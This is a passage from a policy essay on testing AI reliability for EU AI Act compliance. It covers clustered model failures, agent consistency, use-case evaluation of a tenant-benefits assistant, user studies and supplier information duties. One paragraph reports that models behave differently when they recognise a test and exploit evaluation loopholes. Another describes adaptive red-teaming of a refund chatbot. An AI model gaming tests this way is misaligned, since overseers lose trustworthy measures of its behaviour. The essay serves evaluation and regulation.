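GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were clustered. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its tries were independent, it would get a question right four times in a row 91.5% of the time and complete a family 70% of the time. It actually got a question right four times in a row 97.5% of the time and completed a family 92.4% of the time. When it failed a question, it usually failed it again. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it got wrong in only some of them.

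Failures cluster because the output depends mostly on the input and only partly on randomness. If a model misreads a partly hidden object in a picture, it will probably misread it next time too. Hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues classified. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a well-known version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail had changed.

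The clusters are surprisingly narrow. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one question. A tester with a limited budget will therefore usually learn more by trying many variants once each than by repeating one question. A few repeats still help distinguish random failures from consistent ones.

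Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed runs. Article 15(4) suggests back-up systems as a way to achieve robustness, but a second model from another company is a much weaker back-up if both models misread the same picture.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only questions that had already caused at least one model to fail. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason less before answering, its family score fell from 81% to 63%. Its score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 98% to 55%, but its vision score fell only from 70% to 67%. Any robustness requirement should therefore specify the reasoning setting in its operating conditions,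 especially since a product maker may later lower it to save money.

### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. If a task has ten steps, each 97% reliable, and any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail, the agent will complete about 74% of such tasks. The completion rate would not be much higher if errors clustered on particular inputs, because the ten steps usually have different inputs.

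Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. The Princeton team ran each task five times, reworded each instruction five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats.

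Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Many did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely reworded, which should have been easier to handle. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it consistently. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose considerably.

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by taking the share of successful runs on each task, *p*, calculating (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, and averaging the results. An agent that correctly approves a refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A requirement based on this score therefore also needs a minimum accuracy.

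More recent evidence about reliability is encouraging, at least for some tasks. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran fault-diagnosis agents three times on each case. With a weaker model, Luna, the agents solved 32–36% of cases in only some of the three runs. With a stronger model, Sol, that share fell to 7–8%, while the share of cases solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points, so nearly all the benefit of the stronger model was in consistency. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 50% in version 5.1 and 74% in version 5.2.

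The improvement doesn't apply to every kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 13 agents tried each analytical task three times. In one category, 11 of them never got every decision in a task right on all three attempts. A buyer who saw only their average results could easily miss this.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should become stricter as agents become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but it is not fit to issue refunds without review. A requirement for an agent that works without review could present each refund request five times, worded differently each time, and require the correct decision all five times on at least 99% of requests.

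### Testing only known changes

A developer that knows the list of perturbations can train the model to handle only those. If the list includes swapped letters, the model may learn to handle those and still fail when letters are missing. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping some kinds of perturbation secret, as well as some test cases. The result still covers only the perturbations the tester thought of, so the tester should list them with the result to let a buyer see what is missing.

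The list can also contain changes that rarely happen. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, warns that such tests can diverge from clinical reality, partly because their data don't always resemble routine records in structure and completeness. Xian and colleagues similarly recommend realistic typing errors and distracting medical details over random changes to letters. Unrealistic tests can produce impressive results without protecting anyone, and they could keep a good product off the market.

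### Trading accuracy for robustness

Making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Some found that more robust models did worse on unchanged test data, while others argue that developers can achieve both robustness and accuracy. A regulator doesn't have to settle the debate, but should make sure that a requirement doesn't reward a small gain in one that comes with a large loss in the other.

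Suppose one model gets the dose wrong in 0.08% of summaries of tidy records and 0.5% of summaries of messy ones, while another gets it wrong in 0.15% of both. The first model would fail a requirement that error rates rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points on messy records, and the second would pass. But if one record in ten is messy, the first model's overall error rate is 0.12%, compared with 0.15% for the second. The second model has the lower overall error rate only when more than one record in six is messy.

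The error rate on messy records matters as well as the overall rate, because patients with messy records face more than three times the risk with the first model. Neither model meets the 0.1% limit on all records. The best solution may be to use the first model for tidy records and send messy ones to a person, provided the product can reliably tell them apart. The requirement should therefore set separate limits on the error rates for ordinary and changed inputs, not just limit the difference between them.

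### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Suppose a refund chatbot resists all 3,000 attacks in a published collection. By the rule of three, this suggests a success rate below 0.1%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source. The estimate doesn't cover real attackers, who see what the chatbot refuses and try something else. It may also be too low if the developer trained the model on the published attacks.

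Even a true attack success rate of 0.1% can be too high. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Because failures cluster on particular inputs, an attack that works once will often work again, and the attacker can share it.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers can't anticipate every attack, or guarantee complete protection even against a known one, because attackers keep adapting to new defences. A requirement can instead specify how much effort the system must withstand. For the refund chatbot, it could be:

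> Three experienced testers who know how the system works, with ten working days and 20,000 requests, must not obtain a refund that the company's rules forbid.

The testers must be free to change their methods as they learn about the defences, and should start again when the developer changes those defences. The result still depends on the testers' skill, and a better team with more time might succeed. The company can decide how much testing to require based on what an attacker could gain. Ten days of expert work may be enough for a shop whose agent can give refunds of up to €50, but far too little for a bank whose agent can transfer millions.

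## Testing the model one use at a time

To find out whether a product is accurate enough for a use, somebody has to test it on that use. The product maker usually has to run this test, called a use-case evaluation, because the model provider seldom has the inputs or knows the users.

The work takes six steps:

1. Describe the users and what they need to do.
2. Collect real inputs.
3. List the errors that matter.
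4. Write the marking scheme with people who do the work.
5. Test the whole product, including everything around the model.
6. Test the product with its users.

Some of the most practical guidance is in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which 16 specialist firms tested 17 products that used language models, such as a hospital's report summariser and an airport's chatbot. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the firms tested them. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot is evidence of how firms test and what they find difficult, but not of how accurate the products were.

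### From a helpline to a set of test cases

Suppose a charity builds an assistant on a commercial language model to tell tenants whether they can get a housing benefit. In this invented example, a household qualifies if its income is below €1,800 a month and its savings are below €10,000, and it must apply within 30 days of moving in.

The users are tenants who ask alone, often on a phone and sometimes in a second language. They are deciding whether to apply for the benefit. The description should be this specific because an assistant could explain the benefit accurately and still leave a tenant with the wrong idea about her own case.

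The charity then collects messages that people have sent to its helpline, with their permission and without their names. A typical one is "moved last month, hours got cut, can i get help with rent". It doesn't give the person's income, savings or an exact date, so the model should ask for them. An exam-style question would supply all three facts and test only whether the model can apply the rules.

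Finding or generating relevant test data was the most common difficulty in the pilot, arising in 13 of its 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records for its summariser, but someone still had to annotate them before testers could mark the summaries automatically. Other teams had a language model write the test cases. One tester generated questions for a road-safety chatbot from the same document that the chatbot used to answer them. This makes it easy to cover rare situations, but the questions will tend to use the document's own terms and include the facts it requires, which real users often don't do, so they are better for finding faults than for estimating an error rate.

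IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred, which is enough to find common faults. But by the rule of three, even 200 answers without an error show only that the error rate is below 1.5%. For rare failures, IMDA repeats the pilot report's mistaken claim that roughly 10,000 prompts will detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. A test of that size has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

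The charity settles on 1,000 messages from 1,000 different people.

### The list of errors and the marking scheme

Benefits advisers should help to list the errors, because they have seen what happens after bad advice. Their list might look like this:

| Error | Likely result | How to mark it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells someone who qualifies that she doesn't | She never applies | Critical, with its own error limit |
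| Gets the deadline wrong or leaves it out | She applies too late | Critical, with its own error limit |
| Tells someone who doesn't qualify that he does | He wastes time on an application | Serious, with a looser limit |
| Gives a firm answer without asking for a fact that decides the case | The answer is right only by luck | An error even if the answer is right |
| Gets the office's opening hours wrong | A wasted trip | Minor, part of a weighted score |

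Two advisers then mark the same 50 answers separately. Suppose they disagree on 12, mostly ones like "You may qualify, depending on your savings", which one adviser counts as correct and the other as unhelpful. They have to settle this in the marking scheme before anyone marks the other 950 answers. Otherwise the error rate will depend on who does the marking.

Annotators are often unsure whether a model has broken a rule, even when the rule looks simple. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven chatbots for testing. The chatbots had to discuss television series without spoiling the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, or give factual travel advice. NIST (2025) lists 741 initial judgements on whether a chatbot had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15%) the annotator could not tell.

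Automatic scores can be just as ambiguous. AI Verify Foundation points out that a standard "faithfulness" score may measure whether the source supports every statement in an answer, or only whether the source contradicts any of them. If the charity's assistant invented an exemption for students that the rules never mention, it would fail the first version and pass the second.

IMDA advises organisations to set the pass mark before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. It also recommends "hard gates" for errors that do severe or irreversible harm. Litmus, a service that tests the Singapore government's chatbots with 1,600 prompts, uses both. By default a chatbot needs 95% safe responses, which would allow 80 failures on the full set, but a single piece of harmful specialist advice requires investigation whatever the overall score. The charity could likewise require an investigation,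 whatever the overall score, if the model wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify.

IMDA also lets an organisation relax the pass mark after the test if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard downstream. This is reasonable if the organisation reports both the original and the relaxed mark, because a buyer can then judge the reason.

### Testing the parts as well as the answers

The charity's assistant searches the current benefit rules and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes the answer. Testers should send their messages to the finished product, as a tenant would, because the search and the instructions also affect the error rate.

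But IMDA warns that a product may give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents. Suppose the assistant keeps retrieving last year's rules, and the income limit has not changed since. Its answers will be right until the limit changes, and then many of them will be wrong at once. A tester who also checks the retrieved passages would notice the fault before launch.

Changi General Hospital's product reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up care. The testing firm, SoftServe, first compared the final output with an expert's version. It then also compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guideline to see whether the result matched the product's recommendation. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the fault must be in the last step. Ordinary code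 could do both of these added checks, which reduced the need for a language model as grader. The charity can do the same, because its three rules fit into a few lines of code that calculate the right answer for any tenant whose facts are complete.

Tenants will also ask about evictions or immigration, and the assistant should pass those questions on to an adviser. The tester should count how often the assistant tries to answer them itself, and how often it wrongly refuses a question about the benefit. Changi Airport's chatbot underwent a similar test for wrongful refusals.

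### What happens when people use the model

A product can pass all these tests and still fail when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as that of a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all widely used language models when the study ran in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

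When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

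Information was lost both during the conversations and when people gave their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. People's final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. People were not much good at choosing between them, since only 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

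The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got the advice to lie down in a dark room.

A product maker can use simulated users to look for faults, but not to estimate how often real users will go wrong. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people in the same scenarios.

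### What the study implies for requirements

If a regulator had required medical chatbots to name a relevant condition in at least 90% of written cases, all three models would have passed, with scores of 94.7%, 99.2% and 90.8%, yet the public would have been better off with a search engine. If a product is meant to help people make decisions, the requirement has to apply to the decisions they make with it. A score for the model alone is still useful as a first filter, because it is easy to obtain and a model that fails by itself is unlikely to do well with users.

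The models in this study are old, and newer ones are much better at medical questions, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether such gains will carry over to real users. A newer chatbot may well ask about missing symptoms more often, which would narrow the gap, but only another study with people can show by how much. The participants were also not ill and may have made little effort, which probably lowered all the scores. But the control group was not ill either, so this doesn't explain why people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions.

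Even trained users may do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone either way.

The charity can run a small version of the same study. It recruits 400 people similar to its callers, gives each of them the circumstances of an invented tenant, and asks whether that tenant qualifies. Half use the assistant and half use their usual sources. In each group, 100 people have a tenant who qualifies and 100 have one who doesn't. Suppose the results are:

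| | With the assistant | With usual sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the right conclusion | 150 of 200 (75%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Tenant qualifies, but the person concluded otherwise | 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Tenant doesn't qualify, but the person concluded otherwise | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The assistant seems to help overall by ten percentage points, although the true gain could be from about one point to 19. But all of the gain comes from tenants who don't qualify. Among those who do, slightly more people gave up with the assistant than without it. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the assistant reduces this error, which the advisers listed first because it does the most harm. The charity should not launch the assistant yet. It could have the assistant ask for income and savings before it answers and recommend applying in close cases, then repeat the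 test with new people.

### Three levels of testing in NIST's pilot

The ARIA pilot is unusual because it tested chatbots in three ways and put the results on a common scale. Model testing used a few fixed prompts, from three for the television task to eight for meal planning. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules. In field testing, people used it for ordinary purposes of their own. Annotators judged the conversations, and the people in the last two kinds of test also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined all this into a score from 0 to 10 for how far the chatbot falls short of being valid and reliable, where higher is worse. It published three examples, each with a different chatbot and task:

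| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST cautions against comparing the columns with one another, but within each column a different kind of test gave the worst result. The fixed prompts alone would have made the travel planner look nearly faultless, and the field test alone would not have revealed the meal planner's main weakness, perhaps because ordinary users seldom make requests like the fixed prompt that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results, which is a sensible way to stop a good result from hiding a bad one.

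In field testing, the users' answers implied less risk than the annotators' judgements for the travel and meal planners, but more for the television guide. A satisfied user may not know that the model's answer was wrong, so the charity can't replace its advisers' marks with a satisfaction survey.

Three examples and a handful of fixed prompts don't support firm conclusions, and a score of 2.88 out of 10 can't be converted into an error rate. A regulator could borrow the pilot's design but would have to base its limits on error counts. NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026.

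### Whether general benchmarks predict results in a new use

Testing each use separately would be unnecessary if scores on existing benchmarks predicted how a model would do in a new use. Whether they can depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test on benefit law, for example, may be a valid measure of legal knowledge but a poor measure of whether a model can help a tenant who doesn't mention her savings. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that benchmarks can mislead both research and policy when their tasks are only weakly linked to the ability they are meant to measure. It also offers a checklist for building better benchmarks.

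Test sets for a particular profession are closer to real uses. IMDA mentions HealthBench for healthcare and LegalBench for law, and is developing its own test on Singapore's law. But it notes that these sets are usually meant to test what a model knows, and it strongly encourages makers of specialised products to write their own tests.

The medical study included a direct check on such test sets. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, choosing questions that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across models and scenarios, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results, even though the questions covered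 the same conditions.

A more promising approach is to predict a model's success from what a task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes 18 scales for demands such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of social science. According to a summary of the method in *Scales++* (2025), a language model uses a detailed rubric to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Researchers can build a profile of the abilities of the model being tested by comparing these ratings with the questions it gets right. They can then train a second program, called an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether the model will succeed on a new question.

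*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power on new questions, including ones from tasks and benchmarks that were new to the assessor. Traditional scores are much worse at predicting individual results. This is good evidence that results on one set of tasks can be used to predict results on another, if the tasks are described well enough.

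A regulator still couldn't use such a prediction to show that a product meets a strict error limit. Suppose the assessor predicts that a model will answer 98% of benefit questions correctly, and its predictions for new tasks are usually within two percentage points. The true error rate could be anything from 0% to 4%. That may be precise enough for meeting notes, but not for a limit of 0.1%. The prediction also covers written questions and not the people who ask them, so it would have missed most of what went wrong in the medical study. It is better suited to deciding which products to test first, or which model a product maker should try.

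### Choosing which uses to test

No provider can run a full evaluation for every use of a general-purpose model. Suppose a provider finds 200 uses in its records and can test only 20. It could rank all 200 by expected harm, estimated the same way as for an error limit. Benefits advice would rank high and advertising slogans would rank low.

The ranking depends on guesses, so the provider should reserve some tests to check it. It might test the 15 uses with the highest expected harm and choose the other five at random from the remaining 185. If one of the five is dangerous, the ranking is probably wrong. Even if all five pass, as many as 45% of the 185 could still fail. Choosing all 20 uses at random would lower this figure to about 14%, but would on average include only one or two of those 15. For a fixed budget, it is better to concentrate on the uses with the highest expected harm and state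 that most uses remain untested.

A provider that can't see its customers' uses, such as one that releases downloadable weights, has no records to rank. Public authorities could help by publishing lists of common uses with high expected harm, based on complaints and incident reports.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Test questions often end up in the text that developers use to train models. A model that has seen 300 of 1,000 questions and gets them all right, but gets only 80% of the others right, scores 86%. The charity's helpline messages are a better source than published questions because they have never been online. To keep them private, the charity should make sure its contract forbids the model provider from training on them. The charity can also change the facts between tests. If a tenant's income rises from €1,700 to €1,900, the right answer changes, and a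 model that has memorised the old answer will get it wrong.

Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that this has become more common and that models exploit loopholes in evaluations. These findings are about safety testing, but an accuracy test has the same problem if the model takes more care over a neat exam question than over a hurried message from a tenant.

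The assistant will find it harder to recognise a test if the charity sends real messages through the finished product. The charity can also check after a limited launch whether the assistant behaves differently in tests. Suppose it made errors on 1% of the test messages but on 4% of a sample of real conversations. Either the real messages are harder or the assistant behaves differently in tests. To find out which, the charity can replay the real messages in the test set-up. If the error rate stays at 4%, the messages are harder. If it falls to 1%, the test set-up is making the assistant look better than it is.

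### What a small product maker can afford

Many participants in the Singapore pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on testing over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds. The charity's plan is at the high end of that range, since marking alone would take 200 hours if two advisers each spent six minutes on every one of the 1,000 answers. If the second adviser marked only disputed answers, it would take a little over 100 hours.

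The user test may cost less than product makers expect. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. Seven doctors also had to write the scenarios and agree on the right answers, and the researchers' time must have cost far more than the payments. A charity whose callers rarely use the internet would also have to recruit people in person. Still, many small organisations can afford a test with a few hundred people.

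IMDA suggests that an organisation with little money run the full test once and repeat only a targeted part, such as the prompts that gave borderline results. This is a good way to find faults. But those prompts are harder than average, so the organisation shouldn't use the repeats to estimate the product's overall error rate.

Shared test sets would save much more. Every charity that advises on the same benefit needs the same rules, the same list of errors and many of the same test cases, so one group of advisers could write them for all. But a shared set is more likely to leak, because more people handle it. To reduce that risk, a neutral body could keep the questions and run the tests itself. NIST has begun to do this in a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first tasks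 are about images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so product makers in most other fields will have to wait or organise their own. Even with a shared set, each maker would need to test its own product with its own users.

Help from specialist testers is growing slowly. Singapore made its pilot programme permanent in July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the programme connects companies that build or use AI products with testing firms. The latest group that AI Verify Foundation presented had 13 of these pairs, a useful number for developing methods but tiny compared with the number of products on sale.

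A small maker can also spread the testing over a staged release. Seven of the 17 products in the pilot were still in beta or available only to selected users. The charity could begin with 500 conversations in which an adviser reads every answer before the tenant sees it. If the assistant makes a critical error in 1% of conversations, the advisers will almost certainly see at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, they have only a 39% chance of seeing one, and would need about 5,000 conversations to be nearly certain of it. The charity should therefore decide before launch how many conversations each stage needs and which errors will stop the release, because it will be tempted to stop checking too early if the first 500 conversations contain no critical error.

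## Handing the evidence to product makers and keeping it current

Product makers depend on the model provider for some information about the model. For example, a firm that sells drug-dose summaries can measure how often its product gets a dose wrong, but it can't easily find out that nobody tested the underlying model on children's doses, or that the provider plans to replace the model in March.

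Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what suppliers may need to share so that a high-risk product can meet Article 15. His list includes:

- average performance, and how much it varies between inputs, over time and between contexts
- events that can make performance worse
- the methods and scope of the supplier's tests
- known faults and vulnerabilities
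- updates, when they become available

A product maker that relies on stated confidence also needs calibration results for its subject.

### What Article 53 secures

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires model providers to give product makers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII, in the European Union's 2024 text, lists the minimum contents. For the dose summariser, the list has large gaps:

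| What the product maker needs | Listed in Annex XII? |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks the model is meant for, and products it can go into | Yes |
| Format and maximum size of inputs | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training and test data | Yes, "where applicable" |
| Error rates, overall or by task | No |
| Differences between languages, document types or settings | No |
| Test methods and number of cases | No |
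| Calibration | No |
| Known triggers of failure | No |
| Advance notice of updates, and how long the old version stays available | No |

Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to record its evaluation results, but gives authorities, not product makers, access to them. A provider can supply every item that Annex XII lists for product makers without including a single benchmark score. Model cards usually include some, so Teichmann's comparison of this documentation to a model card is too generous to Annex XII.

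A product maker could still argue that it is entitled to more, because the annex is only a minimum and it is hard to have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing any of its error rates. The provider could reply that these figures are confidential, since Article 53(1)(b) also protects trade secrets. A small product maker is unlikely to win that argument before its launch date.

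The Commission could fix much of this without a new law, because Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XII as technology develops. It could require providers to share the error rates they have already measured, with the test method and number of cases, and to announce updates. It shouldn't demand an error rate for every use, since no provider could supply that.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks the entries intended for product makers. A common form makes models easier to compare, but it largely follows the AI Act's annexes, so a provider can fill in those entries without giving an error rate. Providers that sign the Code also promise to answer further requests when a product maker needs the information to understand the model or comply with the Act, which may be more useful than the form.

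### What Article 25 adds

Article 25(4) gives makers of high-risk products a stronger right. They and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The maker of a meeting-notes tool can't use this provision, because its product isn't high-risk.

Schnurr reads the right as covering only requests that are necessary for a specific legal duty. A request for "all test results" might therefore fail, but the product maker would have a good case for requesting the error rate on discharge letters because it must declare its own product's accuracy. If the supplier considers that figure commercially sensitive, the two firms can sign a non-disclosure agreement. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check evidence about security weaknesses and report the conclusion.

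A second problem is finding the right supplier. Suppose a firm builds a recruitment tool on an office assistant, and the assistant's maker uses another company's model. The recruitment firm may have no contract with the model provider. Schnurr therefore recommends that each firm get the information it needs from its own supplier. This is more practical than having the last firm negotiate with everybody, but each extra link in the chain is another place a warning can get lost. The problem is harder when an agent chooses web services while it runs, because the services' owners may not know that a high-risk product is using them.

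Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk product. This would protect a supplier that did not know where its model would be used, but it would also leave some product makers with no one to ask for the evidence. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in narrow duties for suppliers, but they are not responsible for the paper's conclusions.

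Article 53 exempts most free and open-source models from the documentation duties, but the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. In principle, the developer of an open model therefore owes a written agreement to anyone who builds a high-risk product on it. But the developer may never learn that this person exists, and under Schnurr's reading it would owe nothing without a direct contract about the product.

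Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary office assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants also becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the office assistant out of the high-risk category can therefore also leave the new provider without the evidence. That is fair to the original provider, which never agreed to the use, but the new provider would be unwise to proceed without it.

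Guidance on all this is still missing. In May 2026 the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but they had apparently not appeared by late November. Its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes guidelines on modifications and a voluntary template for monitoring products after sale. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a draft of another item on the list, a template for fundamental rights assessments, is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The Act also allows the AI Office to publish free model contract terms, which would particularly help small firms that can't negotiate with a large provider.

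### A part designed before the car

Car makers have long bought parts that suppliers developed without knowing which vehicle would use them. ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". For example, a company may design a microcontroller without knowing whether it will control brakes or steering.

The supplier writes down the safety requirements and conditions of use it assumes a future vehicle will have for the part, and the protection it expects from the rest of the vehicle, such as a separate circuit that shuts the chip down if it stops responding. It develops the part to meet those requirements and documents the evidence. The vehicle maker later checks each assumption against the actual design. If one doesn't hold, somebody has to assess the effect and change the part or the vehicle, or produce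 new evidence.

A model provider could do the same for a use that it expects to be common. A sheet for dose extraction might look like this, with invented figures:

| | What the provider assumes or has shown | What the product maker checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Version 4.1, standard reasoning setting, supplied instructions | The product uses the same three |
| Task | Copying drug names and doses from discharge letters | The product doesn't also recommend doses |
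| Inputs | Typed English letters about adults, up to 30 pages | A sample of the hospital's own letters |
| Requirement | At most 0.5% of summaries have a wrong dose before any check | Whether this is strict enough for the product |
| Evidence | 18 errors in 6,000 letters from different patients: 0.3%, with an upper bound of about 0.45% | A test of the finished product |
| Safeguard | Software compares doses with prescription records and catches at least 80% of errors | How many planted errors the software catches |
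| Not tested | Scans, handwriting, children's doses | The product blocks these, or its maker tests them |
| Changes | 90 days' notice, and the old version stays available for a year | Who receives the notice and repeats the tests |

If every assumption holds, at most about 0.09% of summaries (a fifth of 0.45%) will still contain a wrong dose after the software check, just below the 0.1% limit used earlier. But if a third of the hospital's patients have no prescription record, the software can catch only about 53% of the errors, and the upper estimate rises to 0.21%. The model hasn't changed, but the product may now exceed the limit because the hospital doesn't meet one of the provider's assumptions.

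This is much more useful to the product maker than a general benchmark score, because the maker can see which of its circumstances would invalidate the evidence. It is also manageable for the provider, which could write sheets for the twenty uses with the highest expected harm and state plainly that it has no such evidence for the rest.

### Where the analogy fails

A vehicle maker can compare a chip's permitted temperature range with the temperature under the bonnet, but checking whether a hospital's letters resemble the provider's is much harder. Two sets of letters can have the same language, length and format, yet one may contain local abbreviations that the model misreads. The product maker can use the sheet to decide what to check first, but only a test on the hospital's letters will show whether the difference affects the model's accuracy.

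A chip also has a limited set of functions, whereas a language model accepts almost any request. The product maker's own instructions can change how the model behaves, even if the maker uses it for the assumed task. A chip installed in a car usually stays the same, but a provider can replace a model behind an interface without touching the customer's product.

General-purpose AI also has no equivalent of the car industry's shared safety levels. ISO 26262 classifies hazards on a scale from A to D, where D is the most demanding, so a supplier can design for level D and every vehicle maker knows roughly what that means. A model provider that says only that it assumed "high accuracy" has told its customers almost nothing. Tiers of use with actual error limits could fill this role, but no official scheme contains such limits, so each provider has to state its own.

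These differences make the method weaker for models than for chips, but they aren't a good reason to reject it. A provider that releases a model without writing down its assumptions is still making them, and its customers have to guess what they are.

### From the model's steps to the product's result

Even an excellent sheet covers only one part of the product. Suppose an agent prepares a patient's discharge in 20 steps, each right 99% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>).

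If failures at different steps are not independent, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 99% if all 20 steps fail on the same patients, and 80% if no two steps ever fail on the same patient. The product maker has to measure complete tasks because the rate can't be worked out from the provider's figure of 99% per step.

The rest of the product can move the result further in either direction. These examples start from the independent case:

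| Change to the product | Tasks completed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| The first step becomes a search that finds the wrong record 5% of the time | 78% |
| Software catches and repairs 90% of the failures at each step | 98% |
| A person repairs 80% of the wrong final results, but spoils 2% of the right ones | 95% |

Retrieval can also improve the result. If one step needs today's stock of a medicine, a model can't supply it reliably without access to the stock list. How much retrieval helps depends on how often the search finds the right document and how well the model uses it. The provider can't measure either for a database it has never seen.

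Improving one part can even make another part worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes what its risk scores mean. The alarm system was tested with the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Each maker could truthfully report that its own system had passed its tests, so the hospital, or whoever connected the two systems, has to test them together after the update.

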